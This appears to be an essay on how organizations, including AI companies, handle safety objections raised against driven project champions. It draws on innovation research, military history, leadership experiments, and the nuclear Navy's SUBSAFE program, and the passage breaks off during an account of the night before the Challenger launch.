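# Driven leaders and safety dissent in AI organizations

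## Champions, sponsors and dissenters: the research

Safety dissent is an objection by someone inside an organization that a system, or the plan for releasing it, is too dangerous. Engineers have long raised such objections about rockets, reactors and armored vehicles, and employees of AI companies now raise them about the models their employers build. The objection often reaches a leader who has staked a reputation on the new technology and spent years overcoming opposition to it. Some objectors mistake an ordinary risk for a grave one, while accidents prove others right. In either case, the outcome depends on the two personalities and on who owns the safety requirements, who has stop authority (the recognized power to halt a launch, a test or a training run), and who decides on the objector's next promotion.

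The relevant research comes from separate fields. Business scholars have studied the people who carry inventions through companies, and political scientists have studied how armed forces adopt new weapons and ways of fighting. The economist Albert Hirschman wrote the standard account of how people respond when their organization goes wrong. Few of these writers had safety in mind, and most of the innovation researchers assumed the new thing was worth having.

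### Schön's champion

Donald Schön, a philosopher by training who worked as an industrial consultant, introduced the idea of the champion in a Harvard Business Review article, *Champions for Radical New Inventions* (1963). He wanted to know why inventors in small companies, large corporations and military laboratories all found it so hard to sell new kinds of products to the US military. He argued that established organizations run on stable routines, and that people resist a radical invention because it upsets those routines, even when they have nothing against the inventor. Official channels are little help because they are part of the routine. In his account, an invention gets through only if someone adopts it as a cause, risks their career on it, and uses friendships, favors and informal pressure to keep it alive.

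Schön's champion is an insider. A Japanese review of the later research, *イノベーションを実現するプロダクト・チャンピオン*, defines this champion as someone with authority and prestige who knows how to use a company's informal system and has influence beyond a single specialty. Many champions still need a sponsor, a senior person who gives them money, protection and access without running the project. In the US Army, according to *The Battle of Moore's Chasm And Who Will Win The Next War* (2024), an essay on military innovation, the natural champions are lieutenant colonels and colonels. They have served long enough to know the whole institution and have friends across it, but several layers of generals above them can end the project.

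Renken and Heeks (2019) reviewed research on champions of information systems in *Champions of IS Innovations* and found that Schön's article remains the starting point for research on champions. The broadest review of champions' traits is *Enabling Innovation Champions in Organizations* (2018), for which Reibenspiess, Drechsler and colleagues searched 149 journals and conference proceedings and kept 85 articles. They counted 56 traits that researchers had attributed to champions. The most common were creativity and enthusiasm for new technology (20 articles each), followed by great confidence in one's own mission (16) and willingness to take risks (13). Ten articles described champions who get past conflict by persistently pressing their opinion, often repeating the same arguments.

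This description fits both a champion who saves a good idea from a timid committee and one who pushes a bad idea past a sound committee. There is little research on the second kind, and Reibenspiess and colleagues named negative traits such as narcissism as a gap in the field. They did report that projects with champions tend to perform better, but this link is hard to interpret because promising projects may attract champions. The definition that Renken and Heeks found most common in their field adds to the difficulty. It requires a "decisive contribution to the innovation", which leaves little room for someone who contributed decisively to a product that should have been delayed.

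### Posen, Rosen and Grissom on military change

Armed forces are a good place to study champions because they have strict ranks, long careers and a reputation for resisting change. Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) founded the modern study of military innovation. Posen compared Britain, France and Germany between the world wars and concluded that armed forces, left alone, adopt doctrines that serve their own organizational interests, and that change comes when civilian leaders, alarmed by a foreign threat, force it. Civilians seldom know enough about war to design the change themselves, so they look for mavericks, officers with unconventional ideas who are willing to work with outsiders. His leading example is British air defense. The Royal Air Force favored bombers, but ministers in the late 1930s insisted on fighters, and Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding supplied the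 expertise that turned radar, control rooms and fighter squadrons into a working system.

One weakness in this account is that the civilian eventually leaves. Drake and McClain, two serving American officers, give an example in *Deviance and Innovation* (2024). Defense Secretary Robert Gates forced the services to buy heavy mine-resistant trucks during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but they later returned to the purchasing priorities they had held before he arrived. Drake and McClain allow that the services may have had good reasons, but Gates's order had not changed what they wanted.

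In *Winning the Next War* (1991), Stephen Rosen answered Posen by arguing that innovation comes from within the service. Mavericks rarely succeed, in his view, because they have usually lost the trust of the officers who must agree to the change. Peacetime innovation happens when senior officers whom their colleagues already respect notice a shift in the world and develop what Rosen called a new theory of victory, an account of how the next war will be won. They then turn the theory into concrete tasks that units can train for. To make the change permanent, they open a promotion path so that young officers who practice the new way of war can rise to the top. The process is slow, taking about as long as a lieutenant takes to become an admiral.

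Respected insiders fail too. Drake and McClain cite the Marine Corps, which published a new doctrine, *Warfighting*, in 1989. More than thirty years later, Marines use its terms but in many ways operate as before. Counting cases cannot settle the dispute. Rosen complained that whenever one study tied a factor to innovation, another found innovation without that factor, or even with its opposite. Both theories rest on a handful of histories, and each author chose ones that his theory explains well.

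In 2006 Adam Grissom surveyed research on military innovation and sorted it into four schools. One, following Posen, studied relations between civilians and the military, and another, following Rosen, studied rivalry within a single service. The other two studied military culture and competition between services. Grissom complained that all four explained change from the top down. One of his counterexamples was the German 88-millimeter anti-aircraft gun, which German crews used against tanks in the Spanish Civil War. In 1937 the German Army reviewed its anti-tank weapons and specifically rejected the gun for that purpose, but it became one of the most feared anti-tank weapons of the Second World War.

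Researchers responded with a wave of studies of soldiers adapting in Iraq and Afghanistan, which Griffin (2017) reviewed in *Military Innovation Studies*. Greco (2025), in *Tactical Innovation in the Military*, still finds less attention to change from below than to strategy at the top. One criticism that Griffin collected is important for safety. Sergio Catignani, studying the British army in Afghanistan, argued that excellent improvisation by small units can reduce the pressure on the institution to learn. Similarly, a crew that works around a dangerous fault protects itself but may remove the only sign of the fault that would have reached the designers.

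### Mitchell and Moffett

Two American officers of the 1920s illustrate Rosen's argument. Brigadier General William "Billy" Mitchell, second in command of the Army's Air Service, wanted an independent air force and argued that bombers had made the battleship obsolete. In July 1921 his crews sank the captured German battleship *Ostfriesland* off Virginia. The ship lay at anchor with nobody aboard to fire back or control the flooding, and the Navy disputed how much the test had proved. Mitchell bypassed his superiors and took his case to Congress and the newspapers. In early 1925 his superiors declined to renew his appointment and sent him to Texas at his permanent rank of colonel.

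On September 3, 1925, the Navy airship *Shenandoah* broke up in a storm over Ohio, killing 14 of its crew. Two days later, in a statement to reporters, Mitchell accused the War and Navy Departments of incompetence, criminal negligence and something close to treason. The Army court-martialled him that autumn and found him guilty in December. He resigned in February 1926.

Rear Admiral William Moffett also wanted aircraft, but inside the fleet. He had commanded a battleship and was not a pilot. As first chief of the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics, from 1921 until his death in 1933, he spent much of his effort on personnel rules. He kept aviators in the regular line of the Navy, where they competed for the same promotions as everyone else. He backed an observer's qualification that let older officers join the aviation community without becoming pilots, and earned it himself. A 1926 law reserved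 command of aircraft carriers for officers with aviation qualifications. A young officer could now fly and still hope to become an admiral, and when war came in 1941 the Navy had senior officers who had spent years working with carriers.

The contrast favors Rosen, but not cleanly, because Mitchell, the maverick, helped create the political pressure that put the rules of the institution Moffett built into law. The 1926 law followed the advice of a board that President Coolidge had appointed in September 1925, during the uproar over Mitchell and the *Shenandoah*.

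Mitchell's outburst was also partly a safety complaint, and the *Shenandoah*'s captain, Zachary Lansdowne, had raised a quieter one before the flight. Lansdowne was an Ohioan who knew the region's summer thunderstorms, and he had asked the Navy to put off the trip, a publicity tour of Midwestern towns and fairs. The Navy postponed it to early September, and Lansdowne died in the crash. Moffett, the Navy's leading advocate of large airships, went on defending them with the same standing and skill in Washington that helped him promote carriers so successfully. Those qualities made him a model champion, but they didn't help the Navy recognize that carriers were a good cause and airships a bad one. Moffett died in April 1933 aboard the airship *Akron*, which went down in a storm off New Jersey and killed 73 of the 76 people on board.

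### Cover for the champion, and what else it covers

Advice to military leaders has mostly drawn one lesson from this history, which is to protect the innovator. Drake and McClain open their article with James Mattis, the Marine general and later defense secretary, urging senior officers to take the risk of shielding the mavericks in their service. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, was the first director of Project Maven, the Pentagon's early AI program, whose driving force was the Marine colonel Drew Cukor. In *The Role of Leadership in Innovation Diffusion Across Government*, Shanahan draws on that experience and calls on leaders to supply "top cover" and advocacy. He also lists oversight among their duties, but holds that the risks of moving too fast will always be far smaller than the risks of not being bold enough.

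The most developed recent version of this argument is *Delegate to Innovate* (2026), by Thane Clare, a retired Navy captain at a Washington defense institute. Clare argues that the Pentagon spreads authority over so many offices that nobody answers for the result. Major weapons programs now take an average of 12 years to reach first use, while several famous Cold War programs, each under one named leader, took about five. Clare therefore wants the defense secretary to give a single innovator the powers normally held by many officials, and to personally protect that person from the officials' "nit-picking". Clare grants that many of these officials are "only doing their jobs".

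Whether it is safe to shield a champion's project from officials depends on what those officials' jobs are. One may be defending a rival program's budget while another is checking whether a fuel tank will burn. Both send memos and ask for more tests, and to the champion both look like delay. Protection from the first official will also block the second unless someone has written an exception into it. Concealment has a similar effect. Pierce's *Warfighting and Disruptive Technologies* shows that senior officers have often disguised their most disruptive innovations so that they would survive, and people who do not know what a project really is cannot say what is dangerous about it.

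Experience makes the problem worse, even in champions who aren't arrogant. A champion who has overridden twenty objections about cost, turf and habit, and been right each time, has decent grounds for discounting the next one. But if the next one is about safety, that record is misleading. Laboratory experiments also suggest that people may speak up less around powerful leaders.

Clare could reasonably reply that diffuse responsibility is bad for safety too. When a dozen offices each approve a piece of a system, each can assume that another has checked the dangerous part, while a leader who will personally be blamed for an accident has a strong reason to look for that part. This argument is strongest when the leader will still be in post when the harm appears, and would recognize and mind that kind of harm. It is weaker when coming second to a rival would be worse for the leader than an accident.

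Innovation scholars have been slow to study safety dissent because, as Drake and McClain noticed, nearly all studies in their field assume that innovation is good. They themselves compare a military culture's reaction to change with an antibody's response to an infection, which treats objections as obstacles. Yet their main idea, taken from the sociologist Robert Merton, applies just as well to objectors. They argue that innovation counts as deviance in a strict hierarchy because it breaks with expected conduct. Telling a general that a favorite program will kill its crew also breaks with expected conduct. If mavericks deserve protection because an organization punishes people who depart from the norm, safety critics deserve it as much as inventors do.

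Rosen's argument also applies here. A lone engineer who objects to a launch is in roughly Mitchell's position, relying on personal courage and perhaps the press. Engineers have something closer to what Moffett gave the naval aviators if they can build a career on checking other people's designs and the project's leader does not control their promotions.

### Voice and exit

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) examines what a worried insider can do. When a firm or any other organization declines, its customers or members can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain and try to change things from within, which he called voice. Economists had studied exit and political scientists had studied voice, and Hirschman wanted to know how the two affect each other.

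Hirschman began by asking why the Nigerian railway stayed bad even though trucks competed with it for freight, which economists would expect to make it improve. His explanation was that the customers who cared most about good service, and who would have complained loudest, had moved to the trucks, so easy exit had weakened voice. The same can happen to a safety team. If its most alarmed members resign first, those who remain are on average less alarmed, and the leader hears fewer objections even though the danger has not changed.

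Exit can also strengthen voice while it remains a threat, because a manager has more reason to listen to an engineer who might leave than to one who cannot. In Hirschman's scheme, loyalty keeps people arguing when they could leave, but it can also keep them too long. With the Vietnam War in mind, he drew on an account of how the Johnson administration had tamed its internal doubters. The White House let them speak, and even welcomed them as official dissenters, which eased their consciences and let everyone else feel that the other side had been heard. Their objections became predictable and therefore easy to discount. An organization can run a complaints channel the same way while appearing open.

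Hirschman also pointed out that an organization's failures can affect people even after they leave it. A customer can escape a bad car by no longer buying it, but an official who resigns over a reckless foreign policy still lives in the country that pursues it. The official therefore has a reason to stay and argue while there is any chance of influence, and to keep arguing in public after leaving. Many safety dissenters are in the same position, because what a company releases can still affect them after they quit.

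### Comparing the cases

Voice can fail at several different points. An engineer may say nothing, or may speak to a supervisor who lacks the power to act. The warning may reach the right person and get no answer, or get a careful answer that turns out to be wrong. Six questions separate these outcomes, and they make it possible to set a missile program beside a software company:

- Who objected, and what did that person know at the time?
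- Through what channel did the objection travel?
- Did it reach someone with stop authority?
- What answer came back?
- What happened to the person who objected?
- What happened to the system?

The *Shenandoah* shows how much the answers can differ from the legend. The ship's captain, Lansdowne, objected in writing to his superiors through the proper channel. They could have cancelled the flight but only postponed it, and the delay proved too short. They did not punish him, and he died flying the mission. The Navy went on building large airships until it had lost two more, the *Akron* in 1933 and the *Macon* in 1935. Lansdowne's case is therefore an example less of silencing than of a partial concession that let everyone feel they had dealt with the problem. Mitchell, who spoke in public after the crash, did face retaliation, meaning punishment for raising a concern.

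Any set of such cases is seriously biased, because outsiders mostly learn of an objection after a disaster, a lawsuit or a leak. Suppose engineers raise 100 safety objections over ten years, and 10 of them are right. Managers act on 8 of those 10, and no accident follows, so nobody writes about them. They ignore the other 2, and accidents follow. The public hears only about the 2 correct objections that were ignored and concludes that the organization never listens, although it acted on 80 percent of the correct objections. The public also doesn't hear about the 90 mistaken objections or the effort spent investigating them. Leaks add to the bias, because employees who won the argument have little reason to call a reporter, and those who lost choose which documents to hand over.

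Research on champions leans the other way, toward successes. The Cold War programs that Clare holds up as models all succeeded, while equally well-protected leaders whose projects failed have been forgotten. Grissom acknowledged that his field in practice counts a change as an innovation only if it makes forces more effective, so harmful changes are excluded before the analysis starts. Much of the recent work, as Griffin points out, also depended on Western militaries being unusually willing to let scholars in, and armed forces tend to take most interest in such research when they feel ill-prepared for a threat. Private companies have even less obligation to open their files.

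Known cases can show how an objection gets lost and which rule or person might have prevented that, but not how often objections get lost or how often champions are right to press on. The most informative comparisons are between two warnings in the same organization, one heeded and one dismissed, because the leader, the pressure and the organization's habits stay roughly the same while the channel or the response differs.

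## Experiments on powerful leaders and silence

A case history shows what happened under one leader, but not what the same people would have done under another. Experimenters can approach that question by randomly dividing people into groups, changing one thing about the leader and comparing the results. Most of their subjects, though, are students who spend about an hour on an invented problem. Researchers who study real workplaces avoid that weakness, but they can rarely choose which boss each person gets.

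### Leaders who feel powerful

Tost, Gino and Larrick (2013), in *When Power Makes Others Speechless*, ran three experiments on whether a leader's feeling of power silences a team. Before the task, some leaders wrote a few sentences about a time when they had power over someone. This exercise, which psychologists call priming, is meant to make people feel powerful without giving them more actual power. The other team members did not do it.

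In the first experiment, 106 students in 20 teams played a simulated climb of Mount Everest in which each member held different information about weather, health or supplies. Teammates estimated that leaders primed to feel powerful talked 33 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for other leaders. They also rated the primed leaders as less open to ideas. Teams with primed leaders reached 59 percent of their goals, while the other teams reached 76 percent.

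The second experiment tested the feeling of power separately from the title of leader. Forty-eight teams of three tried to solve a murder. Eight of the clues were each known to only one member, so a team that did not share them would probably accuse the wrong suspect. In half the teams, the person who did the writing exercise wore a name tag reading "LEADER". When this leader had written about power, 3 of 12 teams found the murderer, compared with 9 of 12 when the leader had written about a trip to the supermarket. Without the name tag, more than half the teams solved the case whichever topic the person had written about. Teammates found the people who had written about power slightly more autocratic with or without the tag, but only those with the tag got to talk more. Tost and colleagues conclude that the effect requires both a leader who dominates and a team that defers to the title.

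In the third experiment, 38 teams of four chose a chief financial officer from three candidates. The best candidate looked poor until members combined what they knew. None of the nine teams under primed leaders chose that candidate, while five of the nine under unprimed leaders did. Other leaders received a note saying that "everyone has something unique to contribute in this task" and that hearing every view could be critical. With the note, 50 to 60 percent of teams chose correctly, whether or not their leader had been primed. The note may have undone the effect of priming, but the statistical test of that difference gave a p-value of .08, above the usual cutoff of .05, and each group had only about ten teams.

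Priming can also produce demand effects, in which participants guess what the experimenter expects and act accordingly. In the first experiment, primed leaders also had to write about how their memory of power could inform their strategy for the next day, which comes close to telling them to use it. Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021), in *The problem of demand effects in power studies*, tested how far demand effects distort research on power. According to their summary in *Power Manipulation Methods and Demand Effects*, feeling powerful made people slightly bolder when their choices had no real consequences, but had no significant effect when the choices did. They advise researchers to stop using methods that are prone to demand effects. Tost and colleagues partly avoid the problem because they counted solved cases and asked teammates who had not done the exercise, but a leader could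 still have been behaving as the experimenters seemed to expect.

Questions about the data are also a good reason not to rely on this paper alone. Harvard revoked the tenure of its second author, business school professor Francesca Gino, in May 2025 after an internal investigation concluded that she had manipulated data in at least four studies, as GBH News reported in *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). Gino denies any misconduct. This paper was not among those that set off the investigation. However, Many Co-Authors, a project that asked her collaborators who had handled the data in their joint work, lists her as involved in data collection for all three experiments. The project does not check the answers it receives, and none of this shows that anything is wrong with the paper.

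Researchers who worked without Gino also found support for part of the finding, that powerful people listen less. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) combined experiments with data from workplaces. In all four studies, people with more power took less advice, apparently because they were more confident in their own judgment. In the fourth, they were also less accurate. There is less evidence that their subordinates then stop talking.

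### Charismatic leaders

In 2008 Jochen Menges, a leadership researcher, went to hear Barack Obama address a crowd of 200,000 in Berlin. He expected to see joy on people's faces, but they seemed frozen. Menges, Kilduff and colleagues followed this up with three studies in *The awestruck effect* (2015), two of which Menges described in TED's *The dark side of charisma* (2017). In one, students wrote about either a charismatic leader or a leader in general, then watched a happy or sad film clip while a camera recorded their faces. Those who had written about a charismatic leader showed less emotion. In another, students imagined learning that senior management had either welcomed or dropped their project. Those who imagined working for a charismatic boss reported holding back their feelings more, whether the news was good or bad. According to a University of Cambridge summary, the studies involved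 several hundred participants in total in Germany and Switzerland, and leaders who paid attention to each follower as an individual tended to bring emotions out.

Menges argues that hiding emotion takes mental effort, which leaves awestruck followers with less attention for judging what the leader says. This claim goes well beyond what he measured. Nobody in the film experiment had a warning to give, and people who hide their emotions can still give a blunt warning in writing. Later experiments did not find that charisma made people worse at detecting false information, although participants did remember fewer of a charismatic leader's messages.

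Charisma can also do a lot of good. *Experiments on Charisma*, by Antonakis, d'Adda and colleagues, describes the materials for a field experiment, published in 2021, in which they hired temporary workers to sort mail. Some workers heard a standard speech, others heard a charismatic one, and a third group heard a standard speech and were offered extra pay for higher output. The charismatic speech raised output by about 17 percent over the standard one, roughly as much as the extra pay did. In laboratory games where players could put money into a common pot, more charismatic speeches raised contributions by up to 19 percent, though the effect depended on the social setting.

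The Antonakis experiment is better evidence than Menges's film clips because its participants were real workers doing a real job. But more effort is almost always better in sorting mail, and workers don't need to question whether the mail should go out. Antonakis measured effort and Menges measured restraint, so both findings could hold for the same leader, whose staff might work harder and question less.

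### Open managers and psychological safety

Many researchers explain silence at work through psychological safety. Amy Edmondson, who made the idea prominent in 1999, defined it as a team's shared belief that it is safe to take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or contradicting the boss. People who lack that belief can see a problem and still not mention it.

Detert and Burris (2007), in *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, surveyed 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts at a casual restaurant chain about their general managers and their own willingness to speak up, then followed 223 shift managers over ten months. They compared managers' openness, meaning interest in subordinates' ideas and willingness to act on them, with managers' ability to inspire people with a vision. Openness predicted speaking up more consistently, even after controlling for personality and job satisfaction.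 Psychological safety accounted for much of the link, and the manager's behavior mattered most for the best performers.

Nobody assigned managers at random, so useful suggestions could partly explain why some managers were more open. In the larger survey, the same employees rated both their manager and themselves, so a contented server might have given high ratings to both. The general pattern also appears outside restaurants. In 2017, Lance Frazier and colleagues pooled 136 samples with more than 22,000 people and found that psychological safety went together with supportive leadership, information sharing and learning.

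Most of this research counts suggestions for improvement, and warnings may be harder to deliver. MacMillan and colleagues (2020) studied which employees send their leaders information about threats. Employees on good terms with the leader sent less of it, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Those who prioritized such warnings were mainly higher-ranking employees and those who focused on preventing losses in their work. A champion should therefore not take much comfort in hearing no warnings from trusted lieutenants.

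It also matters who hears the concern. *Voice Flows to and around Leaders* (Detert, Burris and colleagues, 2013) found that units at nine credit unions performed better when employees took their ideas to the unit's leader, and worse when they took them to coworkers with little power to change anything. The worse performance may be a cause rather than a result, since struggling units may produce more grumbling among colleagues. Still, a company could have plenty of open discussion about safety that never reaches anyone with the authority to stop work.

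### Sincere dissent and the devil's advocate

If people won't object on their own, a leader can assign someone to play devil's advocate. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, has spent much of her career testing whether this works as well as having a person who really disagrees. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), an excerpt in Spirituality & Health, describes one of her experiments. Participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case with other people whose arguments the experimenters had written in advance. Most of the group favored a low sum. One member either agreed, sincerely argued for a high sum, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked them to. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical words, but the devil's advocate mainly led participants to think of more reasons for the view they already held.

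One possible explanation was that wondering what the advocate really thought distracted participants. Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers (2001) therefore tried three kinds of advocate: one whose true opinion was unknown, one who was known to disagree with the assigned position, and one who was known to believe it. This time they judged the number and quality of participants' solutions. The sincere dissenter did better than all three advocates. The third comparison is the most surprising, because that advocate also believed the position and differed from the sincere dissenter only in having been assigned the role.

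In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that sincere disagreement stimulates other people's thinking, while people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. She adds that a dissenter frees others to think for themselves even when the dissenter is wrong. If so, an organization gains something from mistaken safety objections too, though investigating them still takes resources.

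A devil's advocate may still be useful. Nemeth compared advocates with sincere dissenters, but a company may have no sincere dissenter in the room. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments found that decision-makers did better with a devil's advocate than with expert advice alone. The weakness Nemeth found also applies mainly to argument. If a company pays a team to attack the company's software and the team gets in, it has found a real vulnerability even though the attack was assigned.

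### Escalation of commitment and the exit champion

Even when a sincere objection reaches someone who can act on it, that person may reject it because accepting it means admitting an earlier mistake. Barry Staw tested this in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked 240 business students to play the financial vice president of a struggling company. Half of them chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research, while the other half learned that a predecessor had already chosen. All the students then saw figures showing that the chosen division had since done well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had made the first choice and seen it fail gave that division about $13 million on average. The other three groups averaged between $8 million and $9.5 million.

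Staw called this escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because one is responsible for starting it. A troubled division's greater need for money cannot explain the result, since students who had inherited the failure saw the same figures and gave less. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput (1997) later found a similar pattern in real institutions. They followed 132 California banks for nine years, and the banks were more likely to write off bad loans after senior managers had left.

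Champions are unusually vulnerable to this because they have publicly staked their reputations on the project. Accepting a warning shortly before release means admitting, in front of the people they had to persuade, that months of their own decisions were wrong.

Isabelle Royer, a French management scholar, showed that a whole company can get into the same position. In *Why Bad Projects Are So Hard to Kill* (2003), she reconstructed two failed products, a new kind of eyeglass lens at Essilor and a mineral additive for paper at the building-materials firm Lafarge. Each took years and cost tens of millions of dollars. A champion's faith in the product spread to most of those involved, who saw each setback as a problem to solve on the way to success, while doubters fell silent or went unheard. Royer found little sign of incompetence or deceit.

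Her remedy was an "exit champion", a manager with the temperament and credibility to question that faith, collect hard evidence and push to end the project if it is bad. In both companies, this person was new to the project but was a longtime employee whom top management knew well. Newcomers to a project have no past decision to defend, which fits the bank study, and a long career at the firm makes them harder to dismiss as outsiders. Unlike a devil's advocate, an exit champion looks for new evidence and may end up confirming that the project is sound.

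Royer studied only two cases, and she chose them knowing that both products had failed. An equally determined exit champion could have killed a product that would have succeeded, and nobody would have found out. The projects also failed commercially, so the evidence against them was poor test results and disappointing sales. A dangerous product can sell well, and then the exit champion has to argue for stopping it before any failure is visible.

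### From classrooms and restaurants to AI companies

The percentages in these experiments should not be applied to an AI company. Tost's teams were made up of students who would lose nothing by annoying their leader. An engineer who contradicts a chief executive may risk a promotion, friendships and valuable shares, so the pressure to keep quiet could be much stronger than in a classroom. But a sought-after AI researcher can find another job far more easily than most restaurant workers, and may be less afraid to speak.

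The closest match in this research is *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* (Detert and Trevino, 2010), an interview study of employees at a high-technology company. The employees judged whether it was safe to speak up partly by the behavior of leaders several levels above them, including some they rarely dealt with. In such a company, a patient team manager may not offset a chief executive with a reputation for punishing bad news.

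The type of problem matters as well. Each of Tost's puzzles had a right answer, and the team already had all the information needed to find it. Some safety disputes are like that, such as when one engineer has seen a bad test result that the leader hasn't. Others depend on a forecast of how millions of people will use a system, and a team can share everything it knows and still disagree. Tost and colleagues also allow that a dominant leader may do less harm in an emergency, or when the leader knows far more than everyone else. Many heads of AI companies would say they are in one or both of those positions. Tost and colleagues answer the claim of superior knowledge by arguing that a leader who really needs no input has little reason to assemble a team.

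## The nuclear Navy under Rickover and NASA after Columbia

The Navy's nuclear propulsion program, which Admiral Hyman Rickover ran from 1948 to 1982, has never had a reactor accident, even though those experiments suggest that a leader like him would be dangerous. He talked over people, insulted them and believed, often correctly, that he knew more than anyone else in the room. NASA's managers were more polite, but they lost two space shuttles, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, each with seven people aboard. In both cases, engineers had raised the danger beforehand. After the *Columbia* accident, investigators compared NASA with the nuclear Navy and urged it to follow the Navy in putting different people in charge of safety requirements and schedules.

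### Rickover

Rickover was a naval engineer with no great prospects when the Navy sent him to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in 1946 to learn about atomic power. He came back determined to put a reactor in a submarine. Soon he held two jobs, one in the Navy's Bureau of Ships and the other in the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, so he could request something as a naval officer and approve it as a commission official. The first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, went to sea in January 1955.

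By then the Navy had tried to get rid of Rickover. Selection boards passed him over for rear admiral in 1951 and 1952, which under Navy rules meant he had to retire. His supporters in Congress held up other officers' promotions until the Navy gave way in 1953, and they protected him for most of the next three decades. He was a maverick of the kind Posen described, but he also controlled the promotion path that Rosen thought essential, because officers who wanted a career in nuclear submarines had to pass an interview with him.

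Rickover centralized almost everything. His representatives in shipyards and laboratories reported to him rather than to the local commander, and captains of nuclear ships wrote to him personally about their problems. At headquarters, typists sent him a pink carbon copy of every letter they typed, so he could read his engineers' drafts before their supervisors had softened them. These arrangements gave him control, but they also gave him several ways to learn about problems, so a supervisor who concealed one could expect him to hear about it from someone else.

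Rickover also had engineers send him their recommendations in writing and include the dissenting view when they disagreed. This practice continued after his death. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the program's leaders still insisted on airing minority opinions, and when nobody offered one, they expected managers to supply the criticism themselves.

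Much of what outsiders know about working for Rickover comes from people who stayed and admired him, while those he rejected or drove out have left fewer accounts. Still, two things may explain why his temper did less harm than the experiments would predict. He was hardest on people who hid a fault or could not explain it, so keeping quiet was riskier than speaking. His own interests also favored safety, because Congress would forgive a late or expensive reactor, but one serious accident in a harbor could have ended nuclear propulsion.

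Rickover was much less open to the argument that a ship did not need a reactor. The Navy commissioned its last diesel-electric attack submarines in 1959, and he resisted building more. These boats cost far less, run very quietly on batteries and suit shallow coastal water, and Germany, Sweden and Japan went on building good ones. He may have been right for a navy that has to cross oceans, because a nuclear submarine can travel fast underwater for weeks. But an officer who wanted a mixed fleet had to challenge a man who chose the submarine force's future captains and had Congress's support. Engineers in the program could put a dissent about a valve on record, but they had no comparable way to question whether the Navy should be buying nuclear submarines.

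### The *Thresher* and SUBSAFE

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine *Thresher* made a test dive about 200 miles off Cape Cod while a rescue ship, the *Skylark*, waited on the surface. Shortly after 9 a.m. the crew reported minor difficulties and said they were trying to blow the water out of the ballast tanks. Within minutes the submarine sank to a depth that crushed its hull, killing all 129 people aboard.

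The Navy's court of inquiry concluded that a pipe joint in the engine room had probably burst, spraying water that shorted out electrical equipment. The reactor shut down, and the submarine lost the power to drive itself upward. Emptying the ballast tanks should still have lifted it, but moisture in the compressed air froze and blocked the flow. Engineers later reproduced this fault on a sister ship. Some later analysts, working from underwater sound recordings, think an electrical failure came first.

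The shipyard already had evidence of bad joints. *Thresher* had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the yard, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method and found 14 percent below standard. If those joints were typical, the submarine went to sea with more than 400 bad ones. But the Navy had asked for the tests only if they did not delay the ship, and the yard stopped after those 145. No rule obliged the people who had the test results to act on them, so the ship could sail without anyone overruling an objector.

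Rickover told Congress that the loss of the Thresher reflected the Navy's whole approach to designing, building and inspecting submarines, and that it would be wrong to blame a single joint. His own program's procedures also made it slow to regain propulsion after a reactor shutdown, and his engineers later developed a faster restart.

Two months after the sinking, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a certification program with a deliberately narrow purpose. It covers only what keeps seawater out of the hull and what brings the submarine back to the surface if water gets in. It works in six steps:

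1. Engineers draw a boundary around the hull sections, pipes, valves and controls whose failure could flood the submarine or keep it from surfacing. The special rules apply only inside that boundary.
2. Designers must meet fixed requirements there. After *Thresher*, these brought fewer brazed joints, valves that the crew could shut quickly, and a much more powerful emergency ballast system.
3. Suppliers and shipyards must back each critical part with what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, a record of a test or measurement that someone else can check. A good welder's assurance is not enough.
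4. Anyone who later opens part of the boundary must log what they took apart, reassemble it under the same rules and test it again.
5. Auditors from outside the project inspect the shipyard and the submarine before it goes to sea.
6. After trial dives, the submarine keeps its certificate only while it passes regular inspections. If it falls behind, the Navy restricts how deep it may go.

The program manager, who answers for cost and delivery, cannot relax these requirements without approval from both the engineers responsible for them and the office that checks compliance. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, who then headed the engineering side, described this arrangement to Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003).

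Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, the *Scorpion*, which sank with 99 men in May 1968 and did not have full SUBSAFE certification. The Navy has never lost a certified submarine. At the earlier rate it would have lost about 21 by now, though many of the early losses involved the primitive boats of the 1910s and 1920s, and submarines have improved in other ways. There is more direct evidence for SUBSAFE from January 2005, when the *San Francisco* hit an underwater mountain at high speed. The collision crushed its bow and killed a sailor, but the crew got it to the surface and back to Guam.

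SUBSAFE depends on honest records. Elaine Thomas was a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, that cast steel for submarine hulls. She falsified strength tests from 1985 until a colleague noticed in 2017. Her paperwork looked complete, and earlier checks had failed to catch her. She pleaded guilty in 2021.

### The night before *Challenger*

NASA also had a release review, a required check that a system must pass before use. Before every shuttle flight, contractors and officials at each level certified that their part was ready. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters, argued in a conference call for postponing the next morning's launch of *Challenger*. The rubber O-rings that sealed the joints between booster segments stiffened in the cold. The coldest launch so far, with the seals at about 53 degrees Fahrenheit,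 had produced the worst leak of hot gas past them. The forecast was now below freezing, and Thiokol recommended waiting until it was at least 53 degrees.

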